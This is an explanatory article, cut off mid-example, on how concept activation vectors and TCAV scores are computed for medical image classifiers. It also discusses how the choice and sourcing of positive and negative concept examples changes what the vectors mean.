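# Choosing concept examples for concept activation vectors in medical imaging

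## How a concept activation vector is learned from example images

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a trained neural network that represents a human concept, such as "striped" in a photograph or "microaneurysm" in an image of the retina. Researchers use CAVs to describe, in familiar terms, what an image classifier responds to. The procedure defines the concept only through example images. Researchers collect images that show the concept and other images for contrast, and the CAV is a direction that separates the two groups in the network's internal values.

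A classifier can grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form). Ophthalmologists grade by looking for particular signs. One of the earliest is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a capillary that looks like a red dot. If the classifier was trained only on images and their grades, with no labels for microaneurysms, high accuracy doesn't show whether it uses them, because it could arrive at the right grade from something else that tends to accompany the disease.

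In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that works on a trained network without retraining it. TCAV finds a direction for a concept in the network's activations, then measures how the output for a class changes when activations move along that direction.

### From example images to a vector

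The analyst starts by picking a layer. A network transforms an image in stages, and a cut at any stage splits it into two functions. The first, $f$, turns an image $x$ into the list of $m$ numbers that the layer produces, which is the image's activation. The second, $h_k$, turns that list into the logit for class $k$, meaning the raw output before conversion to a probability:

$$a = f(x) \in \mathbb{R}^m, \qquad \text{logit}_k = h_k(a).$$

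These lists are long. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a common image network, gives 100,352 numbers per image (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025, *FastCAV*). The choice of layer also affects which concepts a vector can capture. Kim and colleagues could pick out colours in almost any layer, while objects and people became easier to pick out in later layers.

The analyst next collects the concept examples, which some papers call the probe dataset. The positive set $P$ holds images that show the concept, and the negative set $N$ holds images to contrast with them. The standard choice for $N$ is a random draw of images, but the choice of $N$ also affects what the vector means. The sets are often small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from an image search engine for some everyday concepts. The analyst then runs every image through the network up to the chosen layer and records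 the activations.

A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of activations. The original software uses a linear support vector machine, which looks for a flat boundary with a wide margin on either side. With labels $t_i = +1$ for positives and $t_i = -1$ for negatives, it chooses weights $w$ and an offset $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - t_i\,(w \cdot a_i + b)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

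where the first term penalises images on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it and the second keeps the weights small. The classifier vector is the normal to that boundary, the direction at right angles to it, pointing towards the positives and scaled to length one: $v_{\text{clf}} = w / \lVert w \rVert$. Logistic regression is a common substitute for the support vector machine and gives a vector of the same kind.

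Separating the training images successfully is almost no evidence that the network represents the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted logistic regression to 148 everyday concepts, normally with 50 positive and 50 negative images each, and separated the training images perfectly every time. Because the activations have many more dimensions than there are training images, a separating plane is easy to find whether or not the network represents the concept. Accuracy on images held back from training is worth reporting instead, though it also has a weakness, discussed below.

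There is a simpler vector that needs no classifier at all. The mean-difference vector is the average activation of the positives minus the average activation of the negatives:

$$v_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} f(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} f(x).$$

A classifier predicts the label from the activations, so it uses any unit that improves the prediction. The mean difference comes from the reverse problem, predicting each unit's activation from the label, so it weights each unit only by how much its average activation differs between the two sets of images.

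Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the mean difference with Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical classifier whose normal is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two means and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each set. If they vary equally in every direction, $\Sigma^{-1}$ only rescales the difference, and the two methods give the same direction. Real activations don't meet this condition. Across seven networks, with 60 concept images and 60 random ones, Schmalwasser and colleagues found average cosine similarities of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between their mean-difference vectors and support-vector-machine vectors, or angles of about 26 to 37 degrees. These vectors are close for spaces with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, but they could still give different results for a particular model.

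Accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between them. On a chest X-ray classifier with concepts taken from radiology reports, the same group measured average accuracies of 0.72 for the mean difference, 0.72 for sparse logistic regression and 0.71 for the support vector machine.

### From the vector to a score

With a vector $v$ in hand, the analyst turns to images of the class under study, say retinas of grade 2. Concept sensitivity is the rate at which the class output changes when an image's activation moves along the CAV:

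$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v .$$

The gradient $\nabla h_k$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each unit of the layer, and its dot product with $v$ combines these rates into the rate of change in the concept's direction. A positive value means that a small step in that direction raises the output for grade 2. The step changes the layer's activations while the image stays the same, and no real retina might produce the resulting activation.

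The TCAV score is the share of the class's images whose concept sensitivity is positive. Writing $X_k$ for the images of class $k$,

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the output for nearly every image of the class, a score near 0 means that it almost never does, and a score near 0.5 means that there is no consistent effect. The score counts how often the output rises and ignores by how much, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the effect is large or that the concept accounts for 90% of the decision. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that ignoring size makes the score unstable for weak concepts, because a slight change in the vector can flip the sign of sensitivities close to zero. They replace each image's 0 or 1 in the count with $\Phi(\alpha S_k(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative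 normal curve and $\alpha$ sets its steepness, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half.

The score doesn't work for a layer with no non-linear operation after it. The gradient at such a layer is the same for every image, so the concept's measured effect always has the same sign, and the score from a single vector is exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) exclude these layers for this reason in *Explaining Explainability*.

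The last step is a check against chance. Any two piles of images give a vector, including two random piles, and that vector gives a score. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random negatives each time. A two-sided t-test then asks whether the mean of the resulting scores differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for testing two hypotheses. Nicolson and colleagues measure the chance level instead of assuming it. They train 30 vectors for the concept, train further vectors with random images on both sides, and compare the two groups of scores with Welch's t-test:

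$$t = \frac{\bar T_C - \bar T_R}{\sqrt{s_C^2/n_C + s_R^2/n_R}} ,$$

where $\bar T_C$ and $\bar T_R$ are the mean scores of the concept vectors and the random vectors, $s_C$ and $s_R$ their standard deviations, and $n_C$ and $n_R$ the numbers of vectors. They call a concept meaningful if $p < 0.01$. The random mean usually lands very near 0.5 anyway.

A trivial effect can pass the significance test if the analyst chooses a large enough number of runs. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Tested against 0.5, 30 runs give a $t$ of about 1.1, which is not significant, while 500 runs give about 4.5, which passes easily.

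The more serious limit is that the positive set usually stays the same in every run and only the negatives change. If all the microaneurysm images came from one camera, all 500 vectors would reflect that camera's characteristics as well as the microaneurysms, and the test would not detect this. An endoscopy study, *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, partly addresses this problem by varying the positives too. For each of two concepts, polyps and surgical instruments, it uses 20 pairs of positive and negative sets, with 45 randomly selected and manually inspected images per set. However, the positives all come from the same three collections.

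### A worked example in two dimensions

In a hypothetical layer with two units, increasing a photograph's brightness raises both activations equally, while microaneurysms raise only the first, by 2. Three negatives of increasing brightness have activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Three positives, matched for brightness, have (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2).

The mean of the positives is (3, 1) and the mean of the negatives is (1, 1). Their difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length one. This is exactly the direction in which microaneurysms move an activation.

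The support vector machine gives a different vector, (1, −1), or about (0.71, −0.71) at length one. In every positive the first unit exceeds the second by 2, and in every negative the two are equal, so the widest margin lies around the line $a_1 - a_2 = 1$, and the vector is the normal to that line. The second unit gets a negative weight, even though it is unrelated to microaneurysms, because subtracting it cancels the brightness and makes the groups easier to separate. The classifier vector splits these six images perfectly, but the mean-difference vector can't, because the dimmest positive and the brightest negative both have a value of 2 on the first unit.

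Now let the rest of the network compute the output for grade 2 as

$$h(a_1, a_2) = 2\max(0,\, a_1 - 1) + 3\max(0,\, a_2 - 2).$$

This model responds to the first unit once that unit's value passes 1, and it also wrongly raises the grade in bright photographs. At (3, 1) the output is 4. A step of 0.1 along (1, 0) raises the output to 4.2, so the concept sensitivity there is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2. Five grade-2 images give the following results.

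| Activation | Gradient | Sensitivity along mean-difference vector (1, 0) | Sensitivity along classifier vector (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 |
| (4, 3) | (2, 3) | 2 | −0.71 |
| (3, 4) | (2, 3) | 2 | −0.71 |
| (0.5, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 | −2.12 |
| TCAV score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

Both columns use the same model and concept examples. Under one score, microaneurysms push most of these images towards grade 2, while under the other they push the opposite way, if anything. The mean-difference column is right, given how the example was built. The classifier vector gives the wrong result on the bright images because a step along it also lowers the second unit, so its score counts the model's response to brightness as a response to microaneurysms.

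Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same difference in trained networks. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions and brightened some hand X-rays, then found the true direction of each concept by comparing each altered image with its original. At every convolutional layer of the network they tested most closely, the mean-difference vector was closer to the true direction, but the classifier vector separated the images better. They conclude that the mean difference suits sensitivity testing, and that a classifier may be better for detecting whether an image contains a concept. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing heat maps of concepts, also builds its CAVs from mean differences, on the grounds that they are more robust to perturbation.

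The mean difference can also mislead, however. It excludes brightness in the example only because the two sets have the same average brightness. If every positive image were one unit brighter, the difference would be (3, 1), which includes brightness, and averaging over more images of the same sort would not remove it. This problem is easier to avoid with an artificial timestamp, where the experimenter controls what else changes, than with clinical signs, which rarely vary in isolation.

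### Why the user's images are part of the explanation

Kim and colleagues developed TCAV partly because they were dissatisfied with saliency maps, the heat maps that colour each pixel by its influence on the output. A saliency map explains one image at a time, which is also the more common kind of explanation in medical imaging, according to *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026). Its inputs are the network and the image under examination. It can highlight a red dot, but the viewer has to decide whether the highlight reflects the dot's colour, its shape or the vessel next to it. With a CAV, the user specifies the concept beforehand by supplying example images, and the resulting score covers a whole class of images. However, the score also depends on those examples. If the microaneurysm images are replaced with another set that has the same label,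 the score may change even though the network has not.

To compare TCAV with saliency maps, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, some accurate and some not, then removed the captions to see whether each network relied on them. TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps from the same networks identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. This is decent evidence for TCAV in a case where the cue is obvious and separable.

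The medical case was a diabetic retinopathy classifier, with no known right answer to check the concept scores against. For grade 4, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, the mildest, microaneurysms scored high as expected, but so did another type of aneurysm finding that is more typical of grade 2. That is consistent with the model's errors, since it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give that finding less weight at grade 1. The score therefore suggested a useful explanation for a known error, but the support for it is one expert's reading and a matching pattern of mistakes. Nobody altered the model's use of the finding to see whether the mistakes went away.

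### Three meanings of a good explanation

Calling a CAV "good" can mean that it is stable, that it represents the concept it is labeled with, or that the score reflects what the model does. Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others.

A vector is stable if repeating the procedure gives nearly the same vector. Researchers measure this with the cosine similarity between runs, or by adding up the variance of the vector's coordinates. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) describe an analyst who gets a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They show that using more random images makes the vector more stable, but not always the score. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that a vector represents the intended concept, since the vectors from the single-camera positives above could also be very stable.

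High held-out accuracy does not show that a vector represents the concept it is labelled with. For each concept, such as "horse", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a classifier and collected images without the concept that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second classifier with those mistakes as its positives. The second classifiers had never seen the concept in training, but they still recognised it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers. The vectors from the two classifiers had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. Much of a horse classifier's accuracy apparently comes from recognising the kind of scene that horses appear in. The experiment used everyday objects, whose surroundings are often informative. The gap could be larger or smaller for retinal signs, but there is no reason to assume that the problem disappears.

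Schnoor and colleagues distinguish between whether a network encodes a concept, which classifier accuracy addresses, and whether it uses the concept for a prediction, which concept sensitivity addresses. A retinal network might encode which camera took an image without using that information to grade the image. Because the sensitivity score depends on the gradient, a concept that the model ignores should score as unimportant. *ICON decomposition* (2026) argues that in practice it often doesn't, because a concept's score also includes the contributions of correlated concepts.

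The best test of this last property uses a model whose predictions have a known basis. Pahde and colleagues built such a test with images of synthetic birds, where a single body part defines each class and the other parts vary at random. A network has to rely on the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. On two of the three networks, mean-difference vectors gave the most extreme score possible, while classifier vectors gave less extreme scores. On the third, every kind of vector gave the most extreme score, but maps of where the sensitivity came from did not cleanly isolate the defining part.

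## Where medical concept examples come from

Anyone can find pictures of stripes with an image search, but finding images of an atypical pigment network, an uneven mesh of brown lines in a mole, takes someone trained to recognise it, whose time is expensive. Researchers therefore mostly reuse labels that doctors made for another purpose, or generate labels with software. A label may apply to a whole photograph, a patch of tissue or a sentence in a report. The resulting vector represents whatever the labels mark, which isn't always the concept it is named after.

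### Whole images labelled by experts

The derm7pt dataset covers 1,011 skin lesions, photographed normally and through a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. Experts labelled each lesion for the signs on a seven-point checklist for melanoma. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) used the dataset's 823 images of melanomas and moles to test an existing skin cancer classifier. The number of images per concept ranged from 96 with regular streaks to 390 with irregular dots and globules. They also used PH², a smaller set of 200 images, only 25 of which show regression structures (pale or grey-blue areas that suggest melanoma).

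Most derm7pt signs have three possible values, such as absent, typical and atypical, and the analyst has to reduce these to two sets of images. *E-TCAV* (2026), a method for computing TCAV scores with less computation, uses the "atypical" images as positives for an irregular pigment network and draws its random set from images labelled "absent". Images with a typical network are in neither set, so the vector contrasts an irregular network with no network at all.

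Each label indicates only that the sign is somewhere in the picture. The dataset has no outlines, so *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image* (2023) added them by hand. Without an outline, a positive image for "irregular streaks" also contains the surrounding skin and perhaps a ruler or the dark corners left by a circular lens. Even an outline of the lesion has several signs inside it.

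Artefacts such as rulers are easier to learn than the medical signs. Nicolson and colleagues trained a melanoma classifier and fitted vectors with 70 derm7pt images per concept. With "absent" images as negatives, accuracy was 60–75% for the medical concepts and 80–90% for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which they had labelled themselves. They suspect that the artefacts are less complex. If so, a modest excess of rulers among the positives could affect a vector more than the sign does. Some of the difficulty may also come from the labels, since, as Lucieri and colleagues point out, dermatologists often disagree about these signs.

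*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) covers skin disease more broadly. Two dermatologists chose 48 concepts from the standard clinical vocabulary, such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer". One dermatologist then marked which concepts applied to each of 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection taken from two online atlases. Only 22 of the concepts have at least 50 images. The team also labelled 656 images from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a second collection in which biopsies had confirmed every diagnosis.

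The checks on these labels are weaker than they look. A second dermatologist agreed with 97.6% of the concept labels on 323 images, but was shown the existing labels and asked which were right, so this figure is little evidence about missed signs. In a separate check, two other dermatologists labelled 956 images from scratch and agreed with SkinCon 94% of the time. According to *DermKG* (2026), a diagnosis system built on the same data, images have an average of 3.11 of the 48 concepts. If the 94% counts every pairing of image and concept, a person who marked no concepts would score about 93.5%.

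Missed signs put positive examples into the negative set, and they don't occur at random. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) audited SkinCon by comparing images of the same disease on light and dark skin. The odds of a label for erythema, or redness, were 0.17 times as high on dark skin. If 60% of the light-skin images of a disease were labelled with erythema, about 20% of the dark-skin images would be. The odds of labels for darkened and lightened patches were 6.2 and 4.5 times as high on dark skin, while two signs that don't depend on colour showed no clear difference.

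Some of the pigment difference may be real, because inflammation more often leaves dark marks on darker skin. The erythema difference probably arises because redness is harder to see in photographs of darker skin, although a check against separate captions was too small to confirm this. Either way, an analyst who samples erythema positives and negatives from SkinCon will tend to get lighter skin among the positives. Li and colleagues didn't fit CAVs, but a concept model they trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25. Matching the two sets for skin tone would help, but unlabelled erythema would remain among the dark-skinned negatives. Automatic cleaning doesn't look promising, since three label-error detectors were worse at finding possible omissions than a baseline that used only the disease.

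Concept images can also overlap with a model's training data. Daneshjou and colleagues used 50 pairs of positive and negative images per concept to explain the mistakes of DeepDerm, a skin cancer classifier. Because DeepDerm's training data included some Fitzpatrick 17k images, the researchers ran their tests on DDI. They still derived the concept vectors from Fitzpatrick 17k, and a network may represent images it has memorised differently from new ones.

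*Translating theory into practice* (Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed, 2023) used STARE, a set of 400 retinal photographs with more than 40 kinds of expert annotation. To get at least 45 positive examples per concept, the researchers pooled the annotations into nine groups. One group combines retinal and subretinal exudates, which are deposits at different depths, so its vector can't show whether a model treats them differently. None of the nine groups is named for microaneurysms, even though the models detected diabetic retinopathy. The models were trained on a different collection, EyePACS, and the effect of this mismatch is covered below.

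Similar sets exist for other kinds of image. *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training* (2025) uses 256 breast ultrasound images labelled for seven standard descriptors, 1,185 chest CT slices labelled for six, and 3,099 images of white blood cells labelled for eleven. A label for the whole image is much more precise when the image shows one cell than when it shows a patient's face.

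### Outlined regions

An outline of the concept lets the analyst remove the rest of the image. *E-TCAV* does this with synthetic pictures of geometric shapes, keeping only the area inside each shape's mask and using 200 of these images per concept. The negative examples need to be masked too, because otherwise the easiest difference to learn is whether an image has been masked.

Outlines take more work than yes-or-no labels, but they are especially useful in the eye, where signs of disease tend to appear together. For this reason, *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) constructs its examples from the FGADR fundus collection instead of using whole photographs. It makes only 128 pairs of positive and negative images, because making more would have meant reusing the same source images more often. One way to construct such examples is to paste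 a lesion into another image, which has its own problems, discussed under purity.

### Patches from annotated slides: the breast cancer study

Pathology slides are so large that one outlined region can supply many examples. Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) were among the first to use CAVs on such slides, in *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*. Treatment for breast cancer depends partly on three markers: the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and a protein called HER2. Pathologists normally test for each with a special stain. The researchers trained a separate network for each marker to predict the result from the routine stain alone.

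Each network classifies a patch of tissue about one millimetre wide as marker-positive tumour, marker-negative tumour or tissue without invasive tumour. To get accurate labels, the team applied the routine stain to a section, scanned it, washed it and restained it for the marker. Pathologists then compared the two aligned images. On test patches, the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for both ER and PR and 0.81 for HER2.

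The researchers asked breast pathologists which visible features were likely to go with the markers, and settled on six concepts:

- high-grade carcinoma, whose cells look very abnormal
- low-grade carcinoma, whose cells look closer to normal
- invasive lobular carcinoma, a type that often grows in lines of single cells
- ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which has not spread out of the milk ducts
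- desmoplastic change, a scar-like reaction in the tissue beside a tumour
- tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, immune cells that have moved into the tumour

Pathologists had outlined regions showing these features on 45 slides, and the researchers randomly sampled at least 100 concept patches from these regions. For contrast, they drew 10 sets of 500 random patches from all tissue areas. They trained 20 support vector machines on activations from the last layer before the network's final classification stage, then computed TCAV scores on 500 patches with known marker status.

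ER-positive predictions were associated with low-grade carcinoma, and ER-negative predictions with infiltrating lymphocytes. PR-positive predictions were more strongly associated with the low-grade, lobular, DCIS and desmoplastic concepts, and PR-negative predictions with the high-grade concept. HER2-negative predictions were more strongly associated with low-grade and lobular carcinoma.

Much of this matches what pathologists already knew, and results from two other methods are partly consistent with it. Pathologists who reviewed saliency maps found that low-grade tumour and lines of cells stood out for ER-positive and PR-positive predictions. When the researchers grouped patches by appearance, several groups with low predictions for all three markers contained many inflammatory cells. These results make it plausible that the networks use such features, but they are weaker evidence that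 each vector isolates its own concept. Low-grade and lobular tumours both tend to be ER-positive and PR-positive, so a "lobular" vector that partly responded to low grade could still produce the expected result.

About two thirds of the labelled patches used to train the ER network contained no invasive tumour. If the random patches had a similar mix, the "low-grade" vector partly separates tumour from other tissue. The study compares scores for the positive and negative classes, which should remove some of that effect because both classes are tumour. The error bars also don't show how much the scores would change with new patients, because all 20 trials drew on the same 45 slides, and patches from one slide share a patient and a batch of stain.

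TCAV also tested only the six features on the list. The grouping by appearance showed that the networks mostly classified patches from mucinous tumours, which were not on the list, as ER-negative and PR-negative, although such tumours are mostly positive. The researchers suggest that the training set had too few of them.

### Labels taken from radiology reports

Hospitals already hold large numbers of chest X-rays with written reports, and software can turn the reports into labels with almost no manual work. The CheXpert labeller, a common tool for this, marks each of a fixed list of findings as present or absent from the report's text alone. A radiologist may leave a minor or long-standing finding out of the report, and the image then appears to be a negative example even though the finding is visible.

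Schmalwasser and colleagues, whose chest X-ray accuracies appear above, also tried images that the labeller had explicitly marked as negative. All three of their methods for fitting a vector had a problem with these images. They attributed it to how the images had been sampled, which a better classifier wouldn't fix.

Errors can accumulate when one model's labels train another. For *CBVLM*, Patrício, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2025) used a classifier trained on CheXpert data to label concepts in 1,601 X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset. No radiologist marked the findings on those images. One finding, a catch-all for other pleural disease, appeared in only four images.

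Dermatology has begun to use expert text too. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) presents SkinLex, a collection five times the size of SkinCon. It combines clinicians' labels with descriptions that a language model converts into SkinCon's 48 concepts. The extra images are valuable for rare signs, but an unmarked concept means something different in the labels than in the descriptions. A clinician working through a list has at least considered each sign, while the writer of a description may not have.

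### Labels from a vision-language model

A vision-language model such as CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers in a shared space, where a picture should be close to a phrase that describes it. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, use this closeness as the concept label. Their method, Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), needs only unlabelled images and a list of words, which can include the 20,000 most common in English. For image $I_i$ and concept $C_k$, the label is the cosine similarity

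$$Y_{i,k} = \frac{\phi_v(I_i)\cdot \phi_t(C_k)}{\lVert \phi_v(I_i)\rVert\,\lVert \phi_t(C_k)\rVert},$$

where $\phi_v$ and $\phi_t$ are the model's encoders for images and text. No image is simply positive or negative. VCR runs the same images through the model under study, stacks their activations as the rows of a matrix $A$, and fits a ridge regression that predicts the column of labels $y_k$:

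$$\hat w_k = \arg\min_{w}\; \lVert A w - y_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The CAV is $\hat w_k$ scaled to length one. The penalty $\lambda$ is necessary because each image has thousands of activations and there are only hundreds of images, so without it many different vectors would fit equally well. VCR then averages the concept sensitivity over all the images, which keeps the effect size that a TCAV score discards. It repeats the process on resampled images and applies a strict correction for the number of concepts.

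Janizek and colleagues studied versions of OpenFlamingo, a model that takes images and text and outputs text. The output they analyzed was the log-probability of the word "malignant". Before using medical images, they trained OpenFlamingo on simple drawings in which features such as a square or a circle predicted the answer to a chosen degree. They measured each feature's true effect by comparing outputs with and without it. Across 800 comparisons, the correlation between VCR's sensitivities and the true effects was 0.53. It was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features, but VCR failed on both pairs that concerned position (left or right, top or bottom).

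The obvious words didn't work for two of the successful pairs, so the researchers used the highest-ranked words instead, with "loops" standing for empty shapes and "bars" for striped ones. Choosing the words after seeing the results makes those two correlations look better than a user could expect in practice.

In a harder test, a misleading feature predicted one answer in training and the opposite answer in the images used for VCR. VCR got the direction of the feature's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for correlating the CLIP labels with the model's answers. This is good evidence that a vector and a gradient can reveal what a model uses even when the example images have misleading correlations, at least for simple shapes.

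On real skin images from DDI, the concept names were often wrong. "Purpura/Petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) was among the concepts that raised the probability of malignancy, but its highest-scoring images showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. "Tattoo" picked out the same ink, and "hair" picked out scalps. On chest X-rays, "wiring" corresponded to pacemaker wires and other devices.

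The researchers tested the ink hypothesis by drawing purple dots on generated pictures of healthy skin. As VCR had predicted, the dots raised the model's predicted probability of malignancy for dark skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but for light skin only without them. This supports the researchers' interpretation of the images, which contradicted the label. Someone who read only the ranked list would have concluded the model was using a genuine clinical sign. Janizek and colleagues recommend using the method to generate hypotheses that people then test, and their results support that use.

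Patrício and colleagues tested labelling quality more directly by asking twelve vision-language models whether particular concepts were present in medical images. This method differs from CLIP similarity, but the task is the same. The best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on images with the concept and on images without it) was 70% on derm7pt, 80% on SkinCon, 81% on the COVID-19 X-rays and 83% on retinal images, all with a few labelled examples in the prompt. Rare concepts were the hardest. The models had around 8 billion parameters, and larger recent ones may do better.

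A model that is 80% accurate can still produce a poor positive set when a concept is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a sign, and the model correctly labels 80% of the images with the sign and 80% of those without it. It will produce 80 true positives and 180 false positives, so fewer than a third of the "positive" images will show the sign. The false positives will also tend to share whatever caused the errors, such as ink, and the vector will partly represent that instead of the sign.

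### Text in place of images

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, go further and make a vector from a phrase alone, with no concept images. They train a linear map $M$ from the space of a vision-language model to the activations of the classifier under study, and a second map $M'$ in the other direction. Writing $u(x)$ for the vision-language model's representation of an image and $f(x)$ for the classifier's activation, training reduces

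$$\lVert M u(x) - f(x)\rVert^2 + \lVert M' f(x) - u(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

plus terms that require images and sentences to survive a round trip through both maps. This needs many images, but none with concept labels. The vector for a phrase $c$ with text representation $t(c)$ is then just $v_c = M\,t(c)$, and testing another idea takes only another sentence.

The method works at the last layer before the output, where a TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, so TextCAVs ranks phrases by the sensitivity itself. Only the ranking is safe to interpret. An ordinary CAV subtracts the negatives, which removes whatever both sets have in common, but $M\,t(c)$ has nothing subtracted. If every mapped sentence contains a shared part $\mu$, so that $v_c = \mu + \delta_c$, the sensitivity for class $k$ is

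$$\nabla h_k \cdot v_c = \nabla h_k \cdot \mu + \nabla h_k \cdot \delta_c .$$

The first term is the same for all sentences. It leaves their order unchanged but can turn a negative value positive.

On everyday photographs, the top phrases for a standard classifier were sensible. Those for the class "albatross", for example, included "gannet" and "seagull". The medical test used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with reports, and a classifier trained on about 369,000 of the X-rays with CheXpert labels. Nicolson and colleagues used 5,000 random sentences from the reports as concepts and checked whether the top 50 for each class were relevant to it. On average 83% were relevant, but only 56% were for atelectasis (collapsed lung).

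The experimenters then deliberately biased a second classifier by removing every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and training it on the rest. Of the top 50 sentences for atelectasis, 44 referred to devices, compared with 13 for the original classifier, and the share relevant to the disease fell to 4%. The method clearly detected this strong bias, but the experimenters knew what to look for, and every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device.

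The 13 sentences from the original classifier are harder to interpret because the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifier uses devices as a clue to atelectasis, the map between the two models is inaccurate, or the gradient is noisy. Report sentences also tend to combine several ideas. One of the top five for atelectasis mentioned a catheter, an improving pleural effusion and the atelectasis itself, so its high rank doesn't show which mattered. Short phrases written for the purpose would avoid combining ideas, but they wouldn't correct errors in the map.

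### Comparing the sources

Expert labels are the best starting point for a claim about one particular clinical sign. When signs usually occur together, outlining the region that shows each sign is worth the extra work. Sources that take less work are more useful for searching through thousands of possible shortcuts, provided that someone looks at the images grouped under each concept name.

| Source | Cost | What the label covers | Likely hidden differences between positives and negatives | Images from the model's own training data? |
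|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images labelled by experts | High: a specialist checks every image | The sign is somewhere in the image | Diagnosis, skin tone, other signs, rulers | Usually not, but some of SkinCon's source images were in DeepDerm's training data |
| Regions outlined by experts | Highest per image | The area inside the outline | Size and position of the region, traces of masking | Depends on the collection |
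| Patches from annotated slides | High per slide, low per extra patch | The kind of tissue the patch came from | Patient, stain, amount of tumour | Gamble and colleagues used slides from the system's tuning set |
| Radiology reports | Low once the reports exist | What the report says about the finding | Unreported findings, devices, severity of illness | Often, because the same archives train the models |
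| Vision-language model | Very low: VCR took 60 to 90 seconds for up to 20,000 concepts | How closely the image matches a word | Anything the model associates with the word, such as ink or a body part | The user chooses the images, but may not know what the model was trained on |
| Text alone | Very low once the map exists | The meaning of a phrase | No sets to compare, but other ideas in the phrase and errors in the map have a similar effect | No concept images, but both TextCAVs tests fitted the map on the classifier's training data |

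## The comparison images and what they do to a vector's meaning

A CAV captures the difference between the positive and negative images, so its meaning depends on the negatives as much as on the positives. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024), which proposes an alternative to CAVs, describes an ordinary CAV as relative, pointing from one concept to another. A vector labelled "irregular streaks" therefore represents irregular streaks as opposed to whatever the negatives show. Even so, analysts usually put more thought into the positives, partly because random images are easy to get.

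### The same positives with different negatives

A hypothetical layer has two units, one that responds to streaks in a mole and one that responds to an even brown colour. The positive examples are moles with streaks, and their average activation is (3, 2).

Suppose one analyst draws negatives at random from a general collection of skin photographs. Some show streaks and most show little brown, so they average (1, 0). A colleague instead uses moles that experts have marked as having no streaks. These are as brown as the positives and average (0, 2). The mean-difference vectors are

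$$v_{\text{random}} = (3,2) - (1,0) = (2,2), \qquad v_{\text{absent}} = (3,2) - (0,2) = (3,0).$$

Now suppose the model has learned that evenly brown moles tend to be harmless. Its melanoma output rises by 1 for each unit of streaks and falls by 1.5 for each unit of brown, so the gradient is (1, −1.5). The sensitivities are

$$(1,-1.5)\cdot(2,2) = -1, \qquad (1,-1.5)\cdot(3,0) = +3.$$

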